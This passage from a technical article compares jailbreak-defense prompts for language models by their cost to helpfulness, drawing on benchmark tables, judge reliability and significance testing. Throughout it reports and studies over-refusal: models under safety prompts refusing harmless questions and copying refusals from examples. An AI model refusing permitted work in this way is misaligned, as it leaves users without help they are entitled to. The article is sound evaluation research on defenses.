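- Helpfulness measures "useful and appropriate assistance".

The combined score is the plain average of the three, so relevance counts in two of them. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Refused | Relevancy | Response quality | Helpfulness | Combined |
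|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 8.0 | 94.92 | 67.88 | 65.20 | 76.00 |
| ICD | 7.2 | 93.24 | 68.75 | 67.52 | 76.52 |
| Goal prioritization | 17.6 | 86.75 | 49.40 | 53.20 | 63.16 |
| Self-reminder | 22.0 | 90.14 | 69.08 | 66.51 | 75.27 |

ICD made almost no difference, reducing refusals by only two questions. The self-reminder caused more refusals than goal prioritization, 55 against 44, but scored 12 points higher on combined quality. A developer's choice between the two would therefore depend on whether they looked only at refusals or only at the combined score.

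The self-reminder's score of 75.27 seems a poor measure of how much help users lost. The model refused 35 more questions than before, yet the combined score fell by less than a point. Part of the reason is that the judge gave refusals a lot of credit. Even if every answered question had received full marks for relevancy, those questions would have contributed only 78 points to the average of 90.14, so the refused questions must have averaged at least 55 percent. Some were partial refusals, which may have included useful help. But a judge could also rate a flat refusal as relevant because it is on the right subject, even though it wouldn't help someone who asked how to stop a Python process.

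Goal prioritization is different because refusals alone can't explain its 18.5-point drop in response quality. Even if all 44 refused questions would have received perfect answers without the defense, and each refusal scored zero, the drop would have been only 17.6 points. So the judge must also have marked down some of the answers the model did give, and under realistic assumptions those account for most of the loss. If the judge saw the safety check that goal prioritization adds before each answer, that may also have lowered the grades.

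Mia and colleagues ran the same test with Qwen3.5-4B as the final model. The self-reminder doubled its refusals from 2.4 to 4.8 percent, or from 6 questions to 12, but raised the combined score from 76.35 to 81.62, the highest of any setup. Goal prioritization lowered the score to 69.55 and ICD to 72.93. The reminder may have improved the answers, or the judge, looking for "appropriate" assistance, may have rewarded a careful tone because XSTest's questions sound dangerous. Reading pairs of answers with and without the reminder would help settle this.

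### Which qualities suffer

A combined score also hides which part of an answer got worse. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, used Just-Eval, a test that rates answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. They ran it on three models with several older defenses and with their own, SAGE, which tells the model to check the request for harm before answering. These are the averages over the five qualities:

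| | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 4.70 | 4.58 | 4.56 |
| Self-reminder | 4.57 | 4.54 | 4.50 |
| ICD | 4.60 | 4.47 | 3.76 |
| Intention analysis | 4.29 | 4.04 | 4.27 |
| Goal prioritization | 3.92 | 3.92 | 4.08 |
| SAGE | 4.42 | 4.39 | 4.44 |

With goal prioritization, depth fell more than any other quality on all three models, by 0.74 to 1.23 points, while factuality fell by at most 0.27. The answers were about as accurate as before but less detailed, which fits the shorter answers that the defense's inventors recorded.

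ICD had the largest loss in the table, 0.80 points on Llama-3.1-8B, but Mia and colleagues found no loss with ICD on the same model. The two teams used different requests, and their versions of ICD may also have differed. Ding and colleagues' version cut the average success rate of seven kinds of jailbreak on Llama from 57 to 11 percent, while Mia and colleagues' version cut the average over nine kinds from 34 to 20 percent. If Ding and colleagues' examples had a stronger effect on the model, they could have increased both the protection and the loss.

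Ding and colleagues also ran the GSM8K word problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 88 percent without a defense and 87 percent with goal prioritization. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured a fall from 81 to 8 percent on the same model, but this was probably due more to unreadable answers or a faulty setup than to lost ability.

### A three-point loss on 33 models

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) tested goal prioritization on the most models, 33 open ones with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. It used 1,120 short questions from the question-and-answer website Quora. The judge, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, graded each reply from 0 (no answer or an unrelated one) to 10 (a complete and direct answer).

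| | Average grade | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 8.62 | |
| AlcaTRAz | 8.35 | −0.27 |
| RA-LLM | 8.28 | −0.34 |
| Goal prioritization | 5.70 | −2.92 |
| Llama Guard | 1.10 | −7.52 |

AlcaTRAz, the researchers' own defense, inserts punctuation into the user's request to disrupt attacks. RA-LLM randomly drops parts of the request. Llama Guard, as used here, screens both requests and replies.

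To choose a judge, the researchers had five people grade 1,104 replies, half of them to harmless questions, and compared 15 candidate models with the people's consensus. Gemma's grades differed from the consensus by 1.42 points on average, with almost no tendency to be too high or too low. The human raters differed from it by 2.11 points on average, so people disagree a good deal about such grades. Reš and colleagues accept that only shifts in large averages are reliable. A loss of 2.92 points over this many answers is far too big to be random error.

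The average doesn't show whether the models refused questions or gave worse answers, though. If refusals scored 0 and all other answers kept their average of 8.62, the models must have refused about 34 percent of the questions. If they refused none, their answers got three points worse on average. Reš and colleagues attribute the loss to excessive caution, but publishing the spread of grades would test this better than the average does. Most models with goal prioritization rarely refused everyday requests in the benchmark by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, so refusing a third of ordinary Quora questions would be surprising.

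### When the authors of a rival defense run the test

Reš and colleagues had a reason to want AlcaTRAz to look good beside goal prioritization, as do most researchers who compare their own new defense with older ones. Such comparisons can favor the new defense without any dishonesty, because researchers know their own method well and have tuned it for months, while they may give an older method one quick attempt.

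The attack results suggest that goal prioritization didn't work properly in Reš and colleagues' test. The judge also graded how fully each reply complied with a harmful request, from 0 to 10. Goal prioritization lowered the average only from 6.65 to 5.98, and the share of replies graded 8 or higher rose from 49.8 to 54.8 percent. By contrast, it cut the average success rate of attacks from 67 to 5 percent on Qwen2.5-7B in Ding and colleagues' test, and from 34 to 6 percent on Llama-3.1-8B in Mia and colleagues'. Reš and colleagues describe the defense as a system prompt, so its placement may have differed from the original, and they may not have used the separate version for Llama models. Some of their 33 models may also have been too small to follow such a long prompt. A developer whose version of goal prioritization blocks most attacks therefore shouldn't assume that it will also lose 2.92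 points.

Llama Guard's grade of 1.10 looks even stranger, since it implies the filter blocked most Quora questions. Luo and Han found that a newer version of Llama Guard, used only to screen replies, lowered AlpacaEval win rates by 4.1 percent on average. Reš and colleagues say their own result may depend on their implementation and that the rejected questions need a closer look.

They also used the same judge to develop AlcaTRAz and to test it. An automated search evolved 50 candidate rules over 105 generations, favoring those that lowered the judge's grades for compliance with attacks. The researchers acknowledge that the winning rule may exploit quirks of that judge. This is a bigger concern for the attack results than for the Quora grades, which the search didn't use. But goal prioritization wasn't developed with a comparable search.

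The defense in *SecurityLingua* extracts the apparent intention from a request and adds it to the system prompt. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on four benchmarks with answer keys, so they didn't use a judge. The table shows percentages.

| | ARC | GPQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Average | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.0 | 46.0 | 88.4 | 50.5 | 69.7 | Not given |
| SecurityLingua | 95.0 | 46.7 | 88.9 | 57.5 | 72.0 | 0 |
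| Intention analysis | 96.0 | 44.5 | 89.5 | 54.2 | 71.1 | 0 |
| Perplexity filter | 96.1 | 44.1 | 86.0 | 51.9 | 69.5 | 8.3 |
| Erase-and-check | 94.0 | 47.1 | 85.6 | 50.6 | 69.3 | 3.8 |
| JDetector | 93.5 | 47.2 | 83.5 | 50.0 | 68.6 | 2.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 84.1 | 39.2 | 70.2 | 38.7 | 58.0 | 4.1 |

SecurityLingua has the highest average score, above even GPT-4 without a defense. Three quarters of that gain comes from GSM8K, where undefended GPT-4 scores suspiciously low, so part of the gain may reflect a change in the form of the answers rather than better arithmetic. The comparison is also limited because it leaves out the self-reminder, ICD and goal prioritization, and because Li and colleagues built one of the other defenses, JDetector, themselves. They promise users a "consistent user experience", but these benchmarks don't test open-ended answers.

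Ding and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because some of its results are unfavorable to SAGE, their own defense. The self-reminder scored higher than SAGE on quality with all three models, and ICD did so with two. These results would be less likely if the researchers had put the older defenses at a disadvantage, even by accident.

### Results from outsiders

Luo and Han tested existing defenses using length-controlled AlpacaEval on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. On average, ICD lowered the win rate by 1.5 percent of its original value and the self-reminder by 6.7 percent. The undefended win rates were between 73 and 80 percent, so the self-reminder's loss was about 5 percentage points. Combining the two defenses lowered the win rate by 9.7 percent of its original value when the self-reminder was applied first and by 13.9 percent when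 ICD was applied first.

Even researchers who didn't invent a defense sometimes change it before testing it. Luo and Han gave ICD ten examples of refused requests, while the original used one or two. They disclose this, so readers know that the 1.5 percent loss was measured with a longer prompt.

Luo and Han also tested GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, with a combination of the self-reminder and several filters. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 84.2 to 85.4, but its refusals on XSTest's safe questions rose from 0 to 7.6 percent (19 of 250). They call the refused questions extreme boundary cases and suggest that the high win rate means the refusals don't harm perceived quality. The win rate can't show this, because AlpacaEval uses different requests and its judge never graded the 19 refusals.

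### What a fair baseline requires

A fair test of an older defense starts with the inventors' exact text, in the version they wrote for that kind of model and in the same place in the prompt. If the new system makes this impossible, the researchers should compare the altered version with the original on at least one model that accepts both. They should also repeat one of the inventors' attack tests. If the defense no longer stops attacks it used to stop, something is wrong with the setup, and the defense's score on harmless requests is also unreliable.

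To keep the comparison fair, researchers who try thousands of versions of their own defense should either tune the older defenses with a similar search or compare them with an untuned version of the new one. The final judge should be a model that played no part in developing any of the defenses. Researchers should test every defense on the same ordinary and sensitive-looking requests and publish the answers so that others can grade them again.

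Finally, people should read some of the answers. *AlcaTRAz* used human raters to help choose a judge, but compared the defenses using the judge's grades alone. The quality scores from Mia and colleagues and the win rates from Luo and Han also came from judges alone. A developer could take 100 pairs of answers from the direct comparison described earlier, hide which one came from the defended model, and have two people choose the more useful answer in each pair. If they disagree with the judge mainly where the defense added caveats or shortened the answer, the judge's preferences are distorting the score.

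## How many test items it takes to detect a loss

Whether researchers use answer keys, refusal counts or judges, a different set of requests would give a somewhat different score, even with the same model and defense. A small test can therefore miss a real loss, and the researchers may then report that the defense caused "no significant drop".

That is a much weaker claim than "no drop". It means that chance alone could plausibly have produced a drop as large as the one observed. Suppose a model answers 8 of 10 questions correctly without a defense and 6 of 10 with it. The 20-point loss isn't significant, because ten questions are too few to tell a harmful defense from bad luck. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns that a nonsignificant result could reflect either equal performance or a test that was too small.

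### The margin of error of a published loss

Suppose the model gets a share p₁ of n₁ items right without the defense and a share p₂ of n₂ items right with it. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The usual margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, because the measured difference lies within that distance of the true one in about 95 percent of samples. With goal prioritization, ChatGPT's wins on AlpacaEval fell from 97 to 96 out of 100. The standard error is √(0.97 · 0.03/100 + 0.96 · 0.04/100) = 0.026, which gives a margin of about 5 points. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a 6-point loss to a 4-point gain.

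The same formula gives these margins for other published results, none of which came with an interval for the choice of items:

| Model and defense | Test | Items | Change in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, goal prioritization | AlpacaEval wins | 100 | −1.0 | ±5.1 |
| ChatGPT, goal prioritization | VicunaEval wins | 80 | −8.8 | ±8.4 |
| ChatGPT, self-reminder | WNLI accuracy | 71 | −0.6 | ±13.7 |
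| ChatGPT, self-reminder | MNLI accuracy | 2,000 | −3.9 | ±2.8 |
| Llama 3, self-reminder | USEBench accuracy | 570 | −2 | ±5.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ICD | USEBench accuracy | 570 | −7 | ±5.6 |
| Llama 3, self-reminder | USEBench refusals | 500 | +57 | ±5.1 |

Llama 3's extra refusals are so numerous that a tenth of the requests would have been enough to detect them. Its measured accuracy loss is two points, but the true loss could be zero or as much as seven. The WNLI result provides very little evidence about the self-reminder's effect, since the whole loss is two answers out of 355 over five runs.

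The VicunaEval result is borderline because the loss is significant at the usual 5 percent level by the margin of error but not by Fisher's exact test. The margin of error assumes the difference follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small samples and for scores near 100 percent. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites a position paper by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova that advises against this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Fisher's exact test doesn't use the approximation, and it gives a probability of about 8 percent for a difference at least this large if the defense had no effect.

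These margins don't account for scoring mistakes. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) raised one model's measured GSM8K accuracy from 0.232 to 0.566 by changing only the rule for extracting answers from its replies. A larger test would have made either figure more precise, but it wouldn't have shown which was right.

### Repeating the same items

Xie and colleagues ran MNLI five times and reported a standard deviation between runs of 0.29 points without the self-reminder and 0.26 with it. An interval based on those figures alone would put the loss at 3.87 points, plus or minus about 0.4. The margin in the table is seven times as wide because it measures the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited sample of items.

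All five runs used the same 2,000 items. Their spread shows how much ChatGPT's answers vary when it sees the same item again, but not how the score would change with another 2,000 items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variation. If a tester asks each of n questions K times with the defense and K times without it, the variance of the measured difference is

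(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

Here σ_A² and σ_B² measure the randomness of the model's answers without and with the defense, and ω² measures how much the defense's real effect varies from question to question. Adding questions shrinks all three terms, while running each question more times shrinks only the σ terms.

*New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer whose users will ask their own questions needs to know the generalized accuracy.

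Repeated runs are still useful when answers vary a lot. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that randomness in the answers is typically the larger source of noise when researchers compare two models, so averaging over repeated runs can greatly reduce the total noise. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce this randomness, because that changes the behavior under test.

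Evaluators have to average the repeated answers to each question before they calculate the standard error. Mai and colleagues ran each USEBench test three times, which produced 1,710 answers to 570 questions. Treating those answers as 1,710 separate questions would shrink the margin from 5.5 points to 3.2 without adding any new questions. *GYROval* (2026) calls this error pseudoreplication.

Near-duplicate questions cause a similar problem. The makers of OR-Bench rewrote each harmful request as five harmless ones, and a defense that triggers a refusal of one version will often do so for its siblings. For groups of m items whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

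1 + ρ(m − 1)

With five versions and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 900 requests carry as much information as 300 unrelated ones.

### Comparing each item with itself

The formula for independent runs ignores useful information, because testers normally give the same items to the defended and undefended models. An item that is easy without the defense is usually easy with it. Pairing the results by item removes this shared difficulty from the comparison.

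Take an invented test of 1,200 problems on which accuracy falls from 80 to 78 percent:

| | Right with defense | Wrong with defense |
|---|---|---|
| Right without defense | 912 | 48 |
| Wrong without defense | 24 | 216 |

Only the 72 problems whose outcome changed can show whether the defense made a difference. If it had no effect on accuracy, a changed problem would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, from 1947, compares the two counts. With b for changes from right to wrong and c for changes from wrong to right, the statistic is

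(b − c)² / (b + c) = (48 − 24)² / 72 = 8

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, prefer an exact version, which uses the probability of getting at least 48 heads in 72 fair coin tosses, about 0.3 percent. This version tests only for losses, so a tester should choose it before seeing the results.

The standard error of a paired difference is

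SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

For the invented test, this gives a loss of 2.0 points, plus or minus 1.4. Treating the same runs as independent widens the margin to plus or minus 3.3, so the loss would no longer look significant. Kübler and colleagues found the same thing with real data. When they compressed parts of Llama-3.1-8B's computation, its accuracy across several benchmarks fell by 0.79 percent. The paired test easily detected the loss, but the test that assumed independent runs did not.

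Published totals don't allow a paired test because they leave out b and c. On VicunaEval, ChatGPT failed to win on 3 prompts without goal prioritization and on 10 with it. If the 3 are among the 10, all seven prompts that changed got worse, and a two-sided exact test gives a p-value of about 0.016. If there is no overlap, ten got worse and three got better, and the p-value is about 0.09. Zhang and colleagues could settle whether the loss is significant by publishing the result for each prompt.

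Results for each item also show changes that cancel out in overall accuracy. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. A defense with a utility change of zero could likewise make answers worse for some users and better for others.

### Choosing the number of items

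A test's power is its probability of detecting a loss of a given size. For 80 percent power and a two-sided 5 percent test, the number of items each model must answer, if the runs are independent, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

where δ is the true loss. For a paired test it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − δ²) / δ²

where d is the share of items whose outcome changes in either direction. These are the requirements for a model that starts at 80 percent:

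| True loss | Independent runs | Paired, 6% of items change | Paired, 14% of items change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25,600 | 4,700 | 11,000 |
| 2 points | 6,500 | 1,200 | 2,700 |
| 5 points | 1,100 | 180 | 430 |
| 10 points | 290 | Not possible | 100 |

A 10-point loss is impossible in the third column because it would require at least 10 percent of the items to change. For the smaller losses, pairing cuts the number of items needed by more than half, even when 14 percent of them change. Halving the loss to be detected roughly quadruples the number of items needed.

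It is hard to know d in advance. In Singh's collection, the median d was 7.7 percent for GSM8K and 14 percent for MMLU. Those figures come from compressed models, and a defense that makes a model write a safety check first may change many more answers. A pilot run of a few hundred items gives a rough estimate, and planning for a somewhat higher value is more cautious.

*Best Practice* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that outside evaluators check the number of items with a power analysis and weigh items and repeated trials against their budget. It doesn't cover refusal tests, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

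If a developer can't run enough items, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping those whose outcome is unlikely to change. They were able to cut MMLU-Pro almost in half while keeping most of the items whose outcome did change. This helps show whether a loss exists, but it exaggerates the size of the loss because the remaining items are more likely to change.

### Showing that a loss is small enough

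A researcher who wants to claim that a defense costs nothing needs a different test. No sample can prove that a loss is exactly zero, but a large enough one can show that the loss is probably smaller than some stated amount. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The tester fixes a tolerance m before seeing any results, then checks whether

measured change − 1.645 · SE > −m

The left side is the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval. If it is above −m, the data rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a loss as large as the tolerance.

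Medical researchers use this test when a new treatment is cheaper or gentler than the old one and only needs to be about as good. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The doctors set a tolerance of 8 points and found a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90 percent interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so they accepted the treatment as non-inferior.

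In the invented test of 1,200 problems, the lower end is −2.0 − 1.645 · 0.70 = −3.2 points. The defense fails with a tolerance of 3 points but passes with a tolerance of 4, even though McNemar's test shows that the loss is real, because a real loss can still be tolerable. Conversely, ChatGPT's one-point change on AlpacaEval isn't significant, but its lower end is about −5.3 points, so the result couldn't support a claim that the loss is under 5 points.

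If the defense truly has no effect, a paired non-inferiority test has 80 percent power with

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² · d / m²

At Singh's median rates of change, a tolerance of 2 points requires about 1,200 items on GSM8K and 2,200 on MMLU. GSM8K has roughly 1,300 problems, which is just enough, but it would need about 3,100 if the defense changed a fifth of the answers. With 570 MMLU questions, the smallest tolerance a test could support at this power is about 4 points. A defense whose true effect is to lower accuracy by 1 point needs four times as many items to pass a 2-point tolerance as one that leaves accuracy unchanged.

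Singh presents his counts as the number of items needed to show equivalence, which means ruling out both a gain and a loss. They give only about 60 percent power for that, because chance variation in either direction can make the test fail. The counts are correct for a one-sided test of whether a defense causes a loss.

The tolerance has to depend on how the model will be used. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines it as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, and recommends a smaller one where mistakes do more harm. Researchers rarely state one. Singh examined 16 published claims that compression had left a model's quality essentially unchanged, and found none with a numerical tolerance set in advance. The inventors of goal prioritization hadn't set one either when they called its impact "acceptable".

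### A neutral text as a control

Even a significant loss may have little to do with safety instructions. Any added text can alter some answers, and so can much smaller changes. Kübler and colleagues note that the same model can respond differently on different hardware, even at temperature zero. They cite a study in which reasoning models' accuracy shifted by up to 9 percent under changes that should have made no difference.

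A tester can separate these effects by adding a third run with a neutral text. It should have the same number of tokens as the defense and the same position in the prompt, but no mention of harm, responsibility or refusal. Two sentences about a shop's opening hours could stand in for the self-reminder. Goal prioritization would need several hundred tokens with two worked examples, both of them ordinary questions with ordinary answers. The loss then splits into two parts:

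defense − none = (neutral − none) + (defense − neutral)

Suppose the model scores 80 percent with no added text, 78.5 with the neutral text and 76 with the defense. Adding text of that length and form accounts for 1.5 points of the loss, and the content of the defense accounts for the other 2.5. Users still experience the full 4-point drop on harmless tasks, so a paper that reported only the difference from the neutral text would understate the loss.

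One neutral text may be unusually harmful or harmless, so it's better to use several. It's also better to test several wordings of the defense. Rewording goal prioritization typically changed ChatGPT's VicunaEval result by about four prompts out of 80, and an interval calculated for a single wording doesn't include that variation.

Testers can also check the procedure itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The earlier method it adapts also used positive controls, which are comparisons with a known difference. For a defense, the null test means running the undefended model twice. If the analysis finds a loss between those runs more often than chance allows, the analysis is flawed. The null test also shows how many answers change without any added text.

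### Testing many defenses and tasks

The 2026 benchmark by Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured accuracy for eleven defenses on three models and five tests, which makes 165 comparisons. If the scores had differed only by chance, a 5 percent significance threshold would have flagged about eight of them, roughly half as losses.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. With 165 comparisons, a result needs a p-value below about 0.0003. Llama's fall from 0.81 to 0.48 on GSM8K with the self-reminder passes easily. Qwen2's fall from 0.80 to 0.75 fails, with a p-value of about 0.002 if the runs are treated as independent, though it might pass with a paired test. Holm's method is less strict but still controls the risk of any false alarm. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/165, the second with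 0.05/164 and so on, and stops at the first failure.

The correction can also determine whether a non-inferiority claim holds. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested compressed coding models on 542 tasks with a tolerance of 3 points, or about 16 tasks. After Holm's correction, two of the model sizes had p-values of 0.051 and missed the 0.05 threshold. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) recommends also correcting for repeated looks at the data, since a tester who checks after every batch and stops when the results look favorable will pass too many defenses.

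A developer who wants to claim that a defense is harmless on all five tasks doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because the defense has to pass each task's test. But if each test has 80 percent power and the results are independent, a harmless defense passes all five only about a third of the time. Raising that to 80 percent requires about 96 percent power on each test, which takes nearly twice as many items.

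## Finding out why a defense lowered the score

A developer who has measured a real loss doesn't always have to give up the defense, because changing one part of the prompt may remove most of the loss. Which part to change depends on the cause, and sorting the failed replies into refused, unreadable and wrong helps narrow that down. Extra refusals suggest that the model has become more likely to refuse in general or is mishandling the defense's examples. Unreadable replies suggest that the defense asks for a different output format than the benchmark does. Wrong answers are harder to trace, since the prompt may have changed how long the model reasons or given it too many instructions to follow at once.

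### A general shift toward refusal

A safety prompt might help the model recognize harm, or the model might already recognize harm and the prompt might only make the model refuse more often. Better recognition should have very little effect on users with harmless requests, but a general increase in refusals would affect them too.

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested both explanations in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, using eight open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless "how to" questions in pairs that shared a verb, such as "construct a false narrative" and "construct a sturdy bridge". For each question, they recorded each model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally, at the last token before the reply. They then reduced each list to its two main dimensions, so every question became a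 point on a plane.

Without a safety prompt, a straight line already separated most of the harmful questions from the harmless ones. None of the three safety prompts tested made the separation noticeably clearer. The prompts moved both groups in similar directions, usually with some movement toward the region where the model refused more often.

The refusal rates are consistent with this. The table shows results for six of the eight models without and with Llama 2's original safety prompt. Each figure is a percentage of 100 requests.

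| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless questions refused | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 19 | 66 → 47 |
| CodeLlama | 3 → 2 | 3 → 22 | 54 → 52 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 51 → 10 | 0 → 5 | 68 → 65 |
| Orca 2 | 70 → 22 | 1 → 5 | 63 → 56 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 77 → 31 | 1 → 2 | 56 → 59 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 30 → 2 | 0 → 4 | 79 → 77 |

The prompt barely improved the safety of Llama 2 and CodeLlama because they already refused nearly every harmful request, yet their false refusals increased the most. These refusals rose by about the same amount in both models, but Llama 2's win rate fell by 19 points and CodeLlama's by only 2. This suggests that refusals can increase on one set of questions without a large loss on another, but with 100 requests per test, the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

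To check whether this shift causes refusals or only accompanies them, Zheng and colleagues turned the safety prompt into a set of adjustable numbers and trained it to push harmful requests toward refusal and harmless ones away from it. Averaged over the eight models, refusals of harmless questions fell from 7.1 percent with the ordinary prompt to 2.0 percent, and the share of harmful requests answered fell from 9.8 to 1.6 percent. *HARC* (2026) describes more direct evidence from earlier work, in which researchers found a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Removing this direction from the model's computation stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

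*HARC* also describes a separate harmfulness direction, which researchers measure at the last token of the user's instruction rather than after it. Zheng and colleagues looked only at the end of the input. A safety prompt could have improved the model's recognition of harm at an earlier token without this showing in their plots. Their evidence that prompts increase refusals is therefore stronger than their evidence that prompts don't improve recognition.

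Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, measured the two effects separately. They call a general rise in refusals a safety shift, and a wider gap between harmful and harmless requests harmfulness discrimination. If p is the probability that the model refuses a request, the mean shift is

mean shift = average p with the defense − average p without it

They calculated it once for harmful requests and once for harmless ones. They measured discrimination as the distance between the two groups' distributions of p with the defense, minus the distance without it.

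Most of their experiments used LLaVA-1.5, which takes images as well as text, but they repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B with the questions in XSTest. With both models, safety instructions and examples in the system message mainly produced a safety shift. Defenses that first restate the request, including intention analysis, mainly improved discrimination.

The result for intention analysis is less convincing in the model's actual replies. On MOSSBench, which contains harmful requests and harmless ones that look dangerous, the defense raised the share of harmless requests the larger LLaVA model answered from 96 to 97 percent, but lowered the share of harmful requests it refused from 30 to 26 percent. The discrepancy may come from how Long and colleagues estimated p. They asked the model to choose between complying and refusing, then measured the probability of each choice. Models tended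 to refuse more often when given this choice than in normal use, and the rank correlation between the two settings across defenses was only 0.59.

A developer can avoid this problem by counting refusals in real replies. Zheng and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each question, enough for a usable estimate of p without access to the model's internals. However, comparing refusal rates in percentage points can make a general rise in refusals look like an improved ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a defense raises refusals from 60 to 90 percent for harmful requests and from 1 to 6 percent for harmless ones. The increases are 30 and 5 points, but in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), they are nearly equal, at 1.79 and 1.84. If danger scores follow logistic distributions of the same width in both groups, lowering the model's threshold for refusal adds the same amount to both log-odds.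 So this defense has probably just lowered the threshold, and refusals will rise by much more than 5 points for harmless requests that look more dangerous.

### Examples that the model mistakes for the task

In-context defense (ICD) depends on the model treating the refused examples as a guide to later requests. The model may respond to the example instead, as Llama 2 did in USEBench when it refused ICD's harmful example rather than responding to the user's question. It may also respond to the user's question but copy the refusal from the example.

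The theorem behind ICD doesn't cover this copying. In the theory of Wei and colleagues, examples of refusals make the model's output more like that of a safe model, which would presumably still explain how to boil an egg. But if the model sees only refusals, they are equally good evidence for the simpler rule of refusing everything.

Checking what the model refuses to do can help the developer tell these failures apart. If it answers a geometry question by declining to give instructions for a bomb, it has responded to the example instead of the question. The developer should then put each example in its own turn of the conversation, as Wei and colleagues did, and run the test again. If the model still refuses harmless requests, the developer should next replace half of the examples that show a refusal with examples of similar length that show an answer. A fall in false refusals would suggest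 that the model had been copying the refusals in its prompt.

Long and colleagues used a mixed set of this kind, with three refused requests and three answered ones in matching forms, such as a bomb tutorial and a cake tutorial. On MOSSBench, with these examples, the larger LLaVA model refused 52 percent of harmful requests, up from 30 percent, and answered 92 percent of harmless ones, down from 96 percent. They didn't compare the set with one containing only refusals, so we can't tell how much the answered examples helped.

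### A required output form

Goal prioritization requires the model to write out a safety check, which can keep a scoring program from reading a correct answer. The check can also make the answer wrong if following the required format leaves the model less able to solve the problem.

Research on structured output shows that requiring a format can impair reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that format restrictions could hurt reasoning but improve classification, and that unreadable answers weren't the main cause of the differences. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared free-form answers from ten newer models with answers in four formats, including JSON, which programs use to exchange data. When they asked for a format without enforcing it, the six open models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points on average across mathematics, science and logic puzzles.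 Three of the four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost nothing on average.

These losses are much smaller than the GSM8K drops of more than 70 points under goal prioritization. When Lee and colleagues requested a format without enforcing it, the largest loss for any model and task was about 25 points. Their formats differ from a written safety check, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the gap makes it less likely that poorer reasoning alone caused the drops, and supports the view that the scoring program couldn't read most of the answers.

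Lee and colleagues had the same scoring problem. Even after they improved their program, it missed correct mathematical answers inside the markup. This exaggerated the loss, so they had a language model compare each answer with the key.

One useful test separates answering from formatting by letting the model answer freely, then having it put the answer into the required form in a second call. Qwen3-32B's score for writing quality fell by 6.8 points when it had to write directly in LaTeX, a typesetting language, but by 0.5 points when it wrote freely and converted the text afterward. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise found that performance recovered when models could reason before producing the required structure. In that study, some models lost points because they ran out of tokens, while others reasoned less well.

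A developer can run the corresponding test on a defense by removing the demand for a safety check, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged, and marking the replies from both versions with the same tolerant program. If the strict scores were far apart but the tolerant scores are similar, the check mostly made answers unreadable to the strict program. If a gap remains under tolerant marking, the check has probably affected the reasoning as well.

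### Removing parts of goal prioritization

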